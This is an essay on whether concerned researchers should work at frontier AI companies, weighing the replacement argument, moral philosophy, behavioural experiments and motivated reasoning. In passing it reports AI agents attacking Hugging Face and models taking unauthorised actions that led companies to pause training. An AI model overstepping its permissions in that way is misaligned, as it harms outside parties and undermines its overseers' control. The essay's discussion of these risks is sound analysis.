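Very few people at a frontier company can decide whether it builds AGI, and the rest can only decide whether to help. One reason to keep helping is the replacement argument, which holds that one's own work does little harm because someone else would do it anyway. Companies make the same argument about their rivals, but an employee is usually much easier to replace than a company.

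### An employee minus a replacement

A person's counterfactual impact in a job is the effect of their work minus the effect a replacement's work would have had. In a simplified example, 5,000 equally productive capability researchers are three years away from AGI, and the date depends only on how much work they do. If one leaves now and nobody fills the post, AGI arrives about five hours later. If the company hires someone nine-tenths as productive, the delay is about half an hour.

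Even a half-hour delay can matter, because a change in the risk of extinction affects everyone alive. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each extra year of safety work before AGI lowers the risk by four percentage points. A half-hour delay then prevents just under 20,000 expected deaths, and a five-hour delay just under 200,000. But about 3,500 people die of all causes every half hour, and AGI might have saved some of them. With these made-up numbers, the researcher still does good by leaving. Leaving would do harm if a year of safety work lowered a 10% risk by less than about 0.7 percentage points.

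The example probably exaggerates what an average researcher can do, because progress also depends on chips and because AI systems now do some of the research. But it understates the effect of an unusually able researcher. A company that offers someone an exceptional sum to stay evidently doubts that the next candidate would be nearly as good, so its best-paid researchers have little basis for calling themselves replaceable. The effect of leaving also depends on where the replacement comes from. Someone hired from a university brings the number of people building AGI back to what it was, but someone hired from a rival company leaves a gap there.

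Safety researchers have to apply the same discount to the good they do. If another competent person would have done most of the same research, they can take credit only for the difference. Their work can also have side effects that raise the risk. Researchers worried about alignment helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. OpenAI then used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. A respected safety researcher can also make a company look more trustworthy than it is, which may reassure legislators and attract recruits.

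The table gives an invented case. Negative numbers mean that the risk falls, and the units are arbitrary.

| Effect on the risk | Well-known safety researcher | Less well-known replacement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better safety methods | −10 | −7 | −3 |
| Earlier release of more capable models | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Trust that the company hasn't earned | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Total | −3 | −3 | 0 |

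Here the job is worth doing, but it makes no difference which of the two people does it, because the well-known researcher is better at the work but also lends the company more credibility. The researcher should leave the job to the replacement if they have something useful to do elsewhere, but stay if nobody competent would replace them.

### Three philosophers on making no difference

Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. People who say their choice makes no difference may mean that someone else would do the same thing, or that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover thought the second claim was usually a mistake. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village, each stealing one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No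 villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit does as much harm as before, spread over more people.

The half-hour delay is similar. A capability researcher adds an imperceptible amount of risk to each person's life, but there are eight billion people.

Glover took the first claim more seriously. If the outcome would be the same either way, someone who judges actions only by their consequences has little reason to refuse. But he pointed out that people who reason this way often ignore side effects, such as the example they set for others. He also considered the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's view that an honest person should refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie prevails. People who hold that view can refuse to build AGI without claiming that this will delay it.

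Two years earlier, the philosopher Bernard Williams had described a case even closer to the situation of AI safety staff. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone keener who will push the research faster. A simple count of consequences favours taking the job. Williams objected that such a count treats George's deepest commitments as just another item to weigh.

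Derek Parfit took up these problems in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. I could be one of the four, but a fifth person will take my place if I go elsewhere, where I could save ten other people by myself. If I credited myself with a quarter of the hundred lives, I would join the rescue, and the ten would die even though the miners would have been saved without me. Parfit argued that I should instead ask what difference my choice makes. For a safety researcher, this means that belonging to an important team is a poor reason to stay if the team would manage equally well without them.

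But Parfit thought an act could be wrong even if it made no difference. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but Parfit held that both acted wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can belong to a set of acts that together do harm. He limited the responsible group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so bystanders do not count as killers.

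The capability researchers at frontier companies plausibly form such a group. If enough of them refused to work on AGI, it would arrive much later, and none of them can excuse themselves by pointing to colleagues who could offer the same excuse. It is much less clear that safety researchers belong to the group. If all of them had chosen other careers, the companies might have built the same models with fewer safeguards. Parfit's principle also doesn't settle what one researcher should do when the others won't stop, especially if that researcher could do some good by staying.

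### How people behave when they have the excuse

Arguments of this kind are common outside AI. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) cite the British politician Boris Johnson's defence of arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016. He told Parliament that if Britain stopped, other Western countries would quickly take its place and would care less about humanitarian law. Anthropic's case for building AI is very close to this. Falk and colleagues also quote Andrew Fastow, who hid losses at Enron as its chief financial officer. He thought the company would have found someone else if he had refused, but said that this "doesn't excuse it".

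Economists have tested how much the excuse affects behaviour. In an early experiment, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) asked people to choose between money and the life of a mouse. Some decided alone, while others bargained in markets where a deal meant the mouse died. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 45.9% of those who decided alone were willing to have a mouse killed for €10, compared with 75.9% in the markets.

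Other economists dispute the conclusion that markets erode morals. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, interpret the results the opposite way. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found the same difference when they repeated the experiment, but concluded after further tests that it came from making the choice repeatedly, which only the people in the markets had done. The experiment was also a poor test of the replacement argument. Ziegler and colleagues point out that each trader could make only one deal, so in any pair who traded, at least one person could have reduced the number of deals by refusing.

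Falk, Neuber and Szech designed a more direct test with 252 participants, mostly students. Some of them decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. Others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others would choose. Each person who chose the killing got €10, but a single such choice was enough to kill all eight of the group's mice. According to an earlier version of the study (Falk and Szech, 2017), 46.0% of participants chose the money when deciding alone, compared with 58.6% in groups, and every mouse in every group died.

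Those who expected others to choose the killing were right. If people in groups had been as willing to refuse as people on their own, all eight would have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred. Participants' choices were closely related to their beliefs about the others. Seventeen people thought nobody else in their group had chosen the money, and only one of them took it. About 18% of those who saw no chance that their own choice would matter still turned the money down.

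The researchers then ran a version in which people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, one person keeping the money cancelled the whole group's donation of €120. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups, and none of the 15 groups made its donation. When the groups learned this and chose again, another 12.5% of participants kept the money. People deciding alone hardly changed their choices. In a further version, group members chose one after another and could see earlier members' choices. Once somebody had kept the money, almost nobody after them chose to donate.

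Falk and Szech also paid 87 people outside the experiment to predict the results. Their predictions closely matched the participants' own beliefs, so the participants apparently did not invent a low opinion of the others to justify taking the money. The replacement argument can therefore change what people do even when they believe it for good reasons.

AI researchers are in a better position than these participants in one respect. Seven participants couldn't save the mice if the eighth chose not to. But no researcher can build AGI alone, so a large group who refused would slow the work even if others carried on.

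Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse in experimental markets. Participants could make small profits by trading, but every trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version, any single trader could supply the whole market, so nobody could prevent a trade by holding back. In that version, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. Only 16% did so when each trader was limited to one deal, and 32% when the limit was three. Telling some participants that many people had traded in earlier sessions made them trade more, which is good evidence that believing others will trade affects behaviour. Participants considered the trades about equally inappropriate in all the markets, so their standards had not dropped even where they broke them more often.

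This effect may have a limit. The data in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) fit the idea that people use the replacement excuse less when a clear social norm forbids the act. Bartling and Özdemir's 2017 working paper concluded more firmly that people did not use the excuse when a norm marked the selfish choice as immoral, but were more inclined to be selfish when no such norm existed and someone else could have acted instead. The vaccine experiment fits poorly with this, because participants used the excuse for trades that most of them considered wrong. A norm may need to be very clear, or other people may need to enforce it, before it can withstand a competitive market.

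There is no settled norm against working for a frontier AI company, and opinions of such jobs range from admiration to condemnation in different circles. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the replacement argument should have the most influence in situations like this. Laboratory experiments with €10 stakes can't show how much it influences a researcher with a career and a family, but such a researcher has more to lose by refusing than the students did.

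### Why Carlsmith joined and Benton left

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 after nearly seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where he spent much of his time studying catastrophic risks from AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species", and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow Anthropic to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

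He also argues that cures and wealth do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, probably even for an entirely selfish person, who would do better to wait at least a few years. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else might build it instead, but he says people can easily misuse this argument. His example is someone who says that others will build it anyway and wants "to be part of the action".

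Carlsmith took the job at Anthropic because he thought he might do more good there than anywhere else. The company wanted him to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should think and behave, and he felt well suited to that. He took seriously the objection that improving such a document would help little if most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from systems that disobey it, as it may. He replied that even an obedient AI might do catastrophic harm if its instructions were bad, and that the document could also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also expected to learn a great deal, after years of writing about frontier companies from a distance.

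He believed that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, because it was unusually likely to do things such as share alignment research and support regulation. But he was wary of counting on the company to do them at a large cost to its business. He also didn't think that whether a company was good for the world settled whether someone should work there. By default, someone who joins an organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But a particular person's work can have the opposite effect, and he thought that some safety researchers at companies worse than Anthropic were right to be there.

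He also worried that colleagues might gradually change his views and that owning company shares might make him reluctant to support costly safety measures. He tried to arrange his life so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value. Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only to publish about his own work there, and he said he would consider leaving if the job kept him from writing freely about other things. He also published his doubts, hoping to stop people from reading his move as a full endorsement of the company.

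One reader commented that Carlsmith's post was "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" that reached the opposite conclusion, and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the objections differently. The treaty suggestion deserves an answer because Carlsmith's choice depends partly on what else he could have done. He writes that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he keeps the details private. His post therefore gives good reasons to think that it is acceptable for a safety-minded person to work at Anthropic, but outsiders can't judge from it whether he personally should.

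Joe Benton, by contrast, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the danger in terms similar to Carlsmith's. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years, and writes that humanity may not survive the transition. He does not single out Anthropic, though he thinks it was partly luck that the company had not had an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

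Benton thinks even holding progress at its present pace could be a win. He is optimistic that the technical means for this can be developed, but says political will is missing, and so is legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves together. He doubts that political will can emerge while a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report incidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessments.

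His choice shows why staying and leaving are not always opposites. What he learned at Anthropic presumably makes him a better evaluator, and the safety team can hire someone else. In Parfit's example, he is the rescuer who lets a fifth person take his place saving the miners and goes to save ten other people. His move helps only if METR can find out enough to matter, which requires the companies or a law to give it access.

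### If every worried employee left

In an October 2026 open letter, Bengio asked AI researchers to leave in larger numbers. He said he wasn't judging those who stay and accepted that they have "real reasons to continue", in particular access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argued that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He concluded that people who truly put safety first should leave.

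He also told them where they could work instead. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and that it and similar groups lack time and people. This strengthens his case, since an employee who leaves for useful work does more good than one who just leaves. But he was also recruiting, and the value of his advice depends on how likely such projects are to succeed.

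One argument for staying is that a mass departure would leave the companies to the people who worry least. Benton says many of his friends in safety research think their companies face a similar choice. Either the companies stop and "less conscientious people take their place", or they continue and may take part in enormous harm. One resignation hardly changes a company's character, but hundreds would. Those who remained would run the safety tests, decide which results to report to managers, and train new recruits.

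The strength of this reply depends on who leaves. If a tenth of the 5,000 capability researchers in the earlier example quit and nobody replaced them, the companies would lose some worried people, but AGI would arrive four months later and the risk would fall by about 1.3 percentage points. If a tenth of the safety staff quit instead, AGI might not come any later and might be less safe. Bengio's appeal to people who put safety first probably persuades safety staff most easily, but their departure may slow the race least. He would do better to persuade more people with jobs like Coxon's.

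Resignations also affect people outside the companies. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and one more capability researcher would have made little difference there. His resignation led Benton to explain his own decision sooner than planned, and Bengio quoted Coxon in the letter. Leaving publicly probably gave Coxon more influence than staying would have. Later resignations may attract less attention, and someone who leaves quietly for a better-paid job sends no message. But if enough respected researchers refuse such work and say why, they could help create the kind of norm that seemed to weaken the replacement excuse in Bartling and Özdemir's experiments.

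The main argument for staying is that safety staff can influence what their companies do, but the record is mixed. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. Employees can force a frontier company to change course if nearly all of them act together, but in this case they did it to bring back the chief executive who was building AGI.

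Safety staff acting alone have had less success at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the company's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. If the team's leaders couldn't get the resources they needed, a junior member had little reason to expect much influence. The leaders' departure didn't noticeably slow the company either.

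Safety staff should have the most influence at Anthropic, and Carlsmith's account of the company's past contains evidence on both sides of the question. He believes the company once took costly steps to avoid advancing the frontier of AI capability, but it later gave up that restraint. It has also revised its safety policy, including by narrowing the security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Carlsmith had not studied the changes closely and thought they might be reasonable, but he took them as a sign that voluntary policies are unreliable protection when competition grows.

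The strongest recent evidence of influence is a September report in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. According to the report, they did so partly in response to the July letter on pacing, which more than 1,300 employees had signed by then. Both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time. The incidents alone might have led to the pauses, and the letter's signatories included Amodei and other executives, so it is hard to know how much the rest of the staff contributed.

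Employees who stay may also have prevented things that never became public, such as the release of a dangerous model. Outsiders can't count these successes or the times managers overruled a safety team, but an employee can. An employee can also decide in advance what a company would have to do, or refuse to do, before they would leave. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

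## Is it motivated reasoning?

Carlsmith took precautions when he joined Anthropic because he worried that his colleagues and his shares might sway his judgement. Critics think this has already happened to many people building AI. Psychologists and economists have studied motivated reasoning for decades, and their findings support some versions of the critics' charge better than others.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

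The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer, and believe it only if they succeed. But their wishes affect which memories, facts and rules of reasoning come to mind. They feel objective while using only part of what they know, and they might have argued just as sincerely for the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to believe it.

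Several of the experiments she reviewed show this happening with memory. In one, researchers led some people to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. Those who thought introversion was desirable recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and in a second experiment, people led to the same view recalled such occasions faster. The effect was limited, since natural extraverts still described themselves as extraverts, only less strongly.

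Wishes can also affect how people reason about evidence. In a well-known puzzle, a witness to a hit-and-run says that the cab was green, and people estimate the chance that it was. They usually rely on the witness and ignore how many of the city's cabs are green. But when researchers asked people to answer as if they were the green cab company's lawyer, they gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. This suggests that they looked for a rule that would help their side, although the experiment couldn't rule out that playing a lawyer simply made them think harder.

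People also examine unwelcome claims more critically. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little. The men showed no such difference, and neither did the women when the article described the risk as minor. In a later experiment, people with a reason to dislike a finding about caffeine listed fewer strengths in the research behind it, though they could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones. So people can think hard about the evidence and still be biased, including AI researchers who know the research on extinction risk well.

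The psychologist Arie Kruglanski focused more on when people stop thinking. He argued that people may settle for the first argument they find if it supports a welcome conclusion, but keep looking if it supports an unwelcome one. Kunda accepted that wishes can shorten or lengthen a search, but she thought they also change what people search for.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda suggested that wanting a particular conclusion may affect only which question people ask themselves. They then tend to look for examples that fit the question. In one study, people asked whether they were extraverted remembered more extraverted behaviour than people asked about introversion. An employee who wonders "Is my company making AI safer?" will think of its safety papers, but might think of its faster models if the question were "Is my company making AI more dangerous?"

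Kunda thought the overall case for motivated reasoning was strong, but she described the evidence for biased memory search as "by no means ironclad". Many of the experiments also have a simpler explanation. In one, smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by an official report on the dangers of smoking, but they may already have thought smoking was fairly safe. Similarly, people who think AI is safe are more likely to take a job building it, so optimism among staff at AI companies doesn't show that the job made anyone optimistic.

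### Lying, dissonance and clear-eyed wanting

A motivated reasoner, unlike a liar, believes what they say. Coxon claimed that some executives sound measured in the press but admit to fear in private. If he is right, those executives are hiding a belief, which is a different fault from motivated reasoning.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with something they have done. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith, people who had done a boring task agreed to tell someone else it was a lot of fun. One group of them later rated the task 1.35 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5, while people who hadn't had to praise it rated it −0.45. Researchers now think this kind of dissonance arises mainly when people freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, which threatens their view of themselves as decent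 and sensible. Motivated reasoning can relieve the discomfort, but it can also happen without dissonance, as when someone reasons in a biased way about a job offer before accepting it.

The condition about free choice may help explain why some people at AI companies keep working there despite a high p(doom). In the experiments, people who had little choice about what they did didn't change their attitudes to fit it. A researcher who thinks the race to AGI will go on regardless may likewise feel little pressure to decide that it is safe. This is speculation, since the experiments involved short essays and dull tasks rather than careers.

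People can also want something badly and judge the risk correctly. A mountaineer may know a peak's death rate accurately and still climb it. A researcher who accepts a 10% risk of extinction for the sake of a sick parent may be making a terrible choice on everyone else's behalf, but that doesn't mean they have misjudged the risk. Evidence that a person gains from building AI therefore fits an explanation based on ordinary priorities as well as it fits motivated reasoning.

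### Bargainers who believe their own side

Lawyers tend to overrate their own clients' chances, but this may be because they took the cases they found convincing. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer avoided this problem in 1995 by assigning people to a side. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes their procedure. Two people read the same 27 pages about a Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had thirty minutes to agree on a payment. Each five-minute round without a settlement cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees, with every $10,000 in the case worth one real dollar. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay the $30,560 that a real judge had awarded after reading the same pages.

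Before bargaining, each participant guessed the judge's award and said what a neutral person would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the true figure earned a bonus, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate it. Some pairs learned their roles as plaintiff or defendant before reading the case, and others only afterwards. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports that 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them later. Both groups had the same facts and the same reasons to settle, and differed only in whether they already had a side when they read the evidence.

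Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis of the combined evidence favoured the hypothesis that knowing one's role makes no difference. They still considered the replication a success, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements. The bias is probably real, but it is smaller than the original figures suggest.

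Babcock and Loewenstein also studied pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to compare local salaries with those in districts that helped its case. The negotiators were experienced and had a lot at stake, but Autor points out that they may have chosen their comparisons as a bargaining tactic without believing in them.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias. They ran the motorcycle case with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their course grades. After reading the case, about half of the pairs were warned that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list their own.

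| | Pairs who made no list | Pairs who listed their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Settled within thirty minutes | 65% | 96% |
| Average amount by which the motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In earlier work, the researchers had only told people about the bias, and this changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. People who heard about it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Knowing what motivated reasoning is therefore gives an AI researcher little protection. Writing out the best case against one's own job may work better. Carlsmith did roughly that in public and took the job anyway, so his decision deserves more trust than that of someone who never tried, though the attempt doesn't prove he was unbiased. As Babcock and colleagues acknowledge, the students may also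 have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

The students had been on their side for about an hour and had little to gain. AI researchers may spend years with a company, so any bias could be much stronger. They also have no judge to tell them whether they are right. Babcock and colleagues doubted that even lawyers learn much from disappointing verdicts, because a lawyer can always blame the judge. AI researchers might have even less chance to learn, since a mistake about superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

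### Choosing not to find out

People can also protect a comfortable belief by avoiding information. Kuang, Dana and Weber tested this with a game in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. One person could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the even split.

In another version, the chooser knew that one option paid them $6 and the other $5, but didn't know what the stranger would get. There was an even chance that the stranger's amounts were the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, the $6 option was better for both people. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. Among the people whose amounts were the same as in the original game, only a little over a third chose the even split.

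Anyone who wanted a fair result would have clicked. Some people apparently share because they don't want to see themselves as selfish, and they keep the extra dollar when they can avoid knowing that they have harmed someone. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations.

Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version in which two people chose, and the stranger lost out only if both chose selfishly. People were much more likely to choose selfishly in this version than when they decided alone. This resembles the experiments with mice and charity donations, in which people in groups relied on others to do the harm.

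Coxon remarked that many people at OpenAI haven't really thought about the stakes. Those people may prefer not to know, but they may equally be busy or find the subject far-fetched. Avoidance is a poor explanation for someone like Hubinger, who has studied the danger closely and talks about it in public. But even someone who knows all about the danger can avoid asking how much their own employer is speeding up the arrival of AGI. Not knowing the answer isn't suspicious in itself, since there is no easy way to find it out, but refusing to read someone else's serious estimate would be.

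### Two beliefs that desire could distort

People who accuse the builders of fooling themselves could be referring to the belief that "the danger is small" or the belief that "my building it makes things safer". In the notation used earlier, the first concerns *p*, the total risk, and the second concerns Δ*p*, the amount by which the builder's own work changes that risk.

A high p(doom) is good evidence that someone hasn't talked themselves into thinking the danger is small, but their wishes may still have lowered their estimate. In one of the dissonance experiments, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but remained opposed. Similarly, someone who says 10% might have said 20% if they worked elsewhere.

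A person's belief that their own work makes things safer can be badly distorted without the distortion showing up in their p(doom). In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out of the race. Suppose everyone agrees that its entry adds 1.5 percentage points by speeding up the race.

| | Flattering view of the company | Harsher view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it builds AGI first | 40% | 20% |
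| Risk if it does, before adding the effect of speed | 12% | 18% |
| Total risk | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| Effect of the company on the risk | Lowers it by 1.7 points | Raises it by 1.1 points |

Someone who held either view would probably give their p(doom) as "about 20%". With eight billion people alive, the company prevents 136 million expected deaths on the flattering view and causes 88 million on the harsher one. A person could therefore be completely honest about the total risk and still be wrong about whether to work there.

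This belief is also easier to distort, because nobody can see what would happen without the company. Kunda reviewed research showing that people are most likely to rate themselves above average on vague qualities such as sensitivity, which they can each define to suit themselves. The tendency weakened when researchers gave them a specific definition. "Responsible" is also vague, so a company that publishes a lot of safety research can define it as doing that, while one with few security breaches can define it as having good security.

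The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each distrusted the company they set out to rival, which gives some reason to suspect motivated reasoning. Bengio says each company now thinks that it alone would use AGI morally. If so, at most one of them is right. Honest people with different information could also disagree like this, but it would be quite a coincidence if their mistakes all favoured their own employers. Part of this pattern can be explained without bias, because people choose employers they already trust.

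Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, philosophers and students at Boston University, think wishful thinking also distorts beliefs about AI's benefits. They write that Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei are more likely to have "drunk their own Kool-Aid" than to be lying when they predict superhuman AI or, in Amodei's case, the end of most diseases within ten years. Someone who overestimates the benefits could think a large risk is worth taking even if they have judged the risk correctly.

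### Moral disengagement

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura described eight ways that ordinary people avoid feeling guilty when they do things their own moral standards condemn. Some involve false beliefs, but others work even when the person fully understands the harm. For example, a soldier may know exactly what an order will do but feel that the officer who gave it is responsible.

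The table pairs Bandura's mechanisms with statements by AI builders. Bandura wasn't writing about AI, and nearly all of the matches are interpretation.

| Mechanism | Closest statement | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying harm by a worthy purpose | Anthropic's case that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states | Interpretation. Someone with a sound reason would say the same |
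| Using mild words | Anthropic's phrase "a calculated bet", for what Coxon calls "gambling with our lives" | Weak. The word "bet" admits that one can lose |
| Comparing oneself with someone worse | Marks's account of developers who fear that less responsible rivals would build AI less safely | Interpretation. The comparison may be accurate |
| Placing responsibility elsewhere | Amodei's description of powerful AI as "inevitable" | Interpretation. A forecast isn't a denial of responsibility, and he asks for laws that would bind him |
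| Spreading responsibility among many people | Coxon's colleagues, who he says accept that "the whole race is happening" | Fairly close, but these are Coxon's words about other people |
| Playing down the consequences | Bengio's former belief that any catastrophic risk was remote | Close. He now describes it this way himself |
| Seeing victims as less than human | The view that intelligent machines would be worthy successors to humanity | Poor. It raises the status of machines without lowering that of people |
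| Blaming the victims | No clear example | None |

Being on this list doesn't make a reason bad, because the list covers good reasons too. A surgeon justifies cutting someone open by its worthy purpose, and nobody thinks the surgeon's conscience has failed. To show that a builder's reason is an excuse, a critic has to show that it is false or that the builder wouldn't accept it from anyone else. If an Anthropic employee finds "someone worse would do it" convincing at Anthropic but not when an OpenAI employee says it, they need to point to a real difference between the companies.

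Bandura, Michael Osofsky and Philip Zimbardo later used the list to study American prisons that carried out executions. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005) reported that members of the execution teams were the most inclined to justify the practice and disclaim personal responsibility. Staff who comforted the families of victims and prisoners rejected such thinking, as did guards who took no part, though less firmly. If AI companies are similar, capability researchers probably make these excuses more than safety researchers do. However, people who already approved of executions may have been more willing to join the teams, so the study can't show that the work changed anyone's thinking.

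### Bengio's account of himself

Bengio has accused himself of motivated reasoning. In his October 2026 letter, he says he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He describes this as "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue with work he loved. He told himself that catastrophic risks, if they were real, were a distant problem that other people would solve in time. After ChatGPT came out, he realised that AI was much more advanced than he had assumed, and "the cognitive dissonance became too much". He decided to devote himself to reducing the risks.

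Bengio's account deserves some weight because few scientists would enjoy telling the people they trained that they had ignored good arguments for the sake of their own work. It also fits Kunda's theory closely, since he kept the comfortable belief while he could still defend it and gave it up when a new product made that too difficult. If he engaged in motivated reasoning, neither intelligence nor expertise is much protection against it.

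But people can't observe their own biases directly, so even Bengio has to infer what went on in his mind. Memory is unreliable here because current beliefs can distort it. Kunda describes an experiment in which people who had been persuaded that brushing their teeth was bad for them recalled brushing less often in the recent past than people who had heard it was healthy. Bengio is now convinced that AI is dangerous, so he may remember the old warnings as more persuasive than he found them at the time.

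Before ChatGPT, he and many others in the field thought that highly capable AI was a long way off. He may have held a reasonable belief on the evidence he had, then changed his mind when better evidence arrived, though he doesn't offer this more flattering explanation himself. He was also writing to persuade AI researchers to leave their jobs, and a confession is a good way to begin such a letter because it invites readers to examine themselves without feeling accused.

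Even if Bengio is entirely right about himself, his mistake was to believe that the danger was small or far away, and Hubinger and Amodei don't say that. They believe that their own work makes things safer, and Bengio's story can't show whether they are mistaken. His recollection shows that a leading AI scientist can plausibly engage in motivated reasoning, but not how many do, or which ones.

### Motives for predicting doom

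Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, instead accuses people who warn about AI of self-interest. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he argues that people who know a lot about AI often benefit from warning of extinction, which he regards as closer to science fiction than to science. He makes the familiar charge that fear impresses investors and brings rules that burden competitors, including those that release their models openly. He adds that warnings attract attention, let a company present its own product as the safe one, and create customers for businesses that help others comply with new rules.

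Most of these are reasons to talk about doom whether or not one believes in it. Ng comes closer to describing motivated reasoning when he talks about people who began with mild warnings, were praised for them, and became steadily more alarmist. He adds that people who have taken a public position feel obliged to stay consistent with it. This is plausible, and Kunda's account of dissonance supports it. Someone who has spent twenty years predicting catastrophe would feel foolish if the danger turned out to be small, and a longtime AI builder would feel the same if it turned out to be large.

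Ng gives almost no evidence that any particular person came to fear AI in this way, and he says that an individual's motives are hard to guess. He also takes a side, since he says he strongly favours open-source AI, which strict safety rules might restrict. His explanation fits companies better than it fits people like Coxon, who gave up Anthropic shares by resigning, although Coxon did receive enormous attention.

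Loyalty to a group can bias people's reasoning, as money can. Kumar and colleagues argue that opposition to AI has become a sign of moral seriousness among academics, writers and artists, and that anyone who breaks with the consensus can expect a pile-on. They think this leads these critics to accept weak arguments, such as the claim that chatbots are an environmental disaster. A year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes a year. People who predict extinction are a different group, and Kumar and colleagues list extinction among the better reasons to worry about AI.

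Still, social pressure could affect anyone whose friends and colleagues agree about AI. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that people can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. A researcher at a safety nonprofit who concluded that the risk was only 0.1% might lose their job, reputation and friends, and so might an employee of a frontier company who concluded that the company was doing harm.

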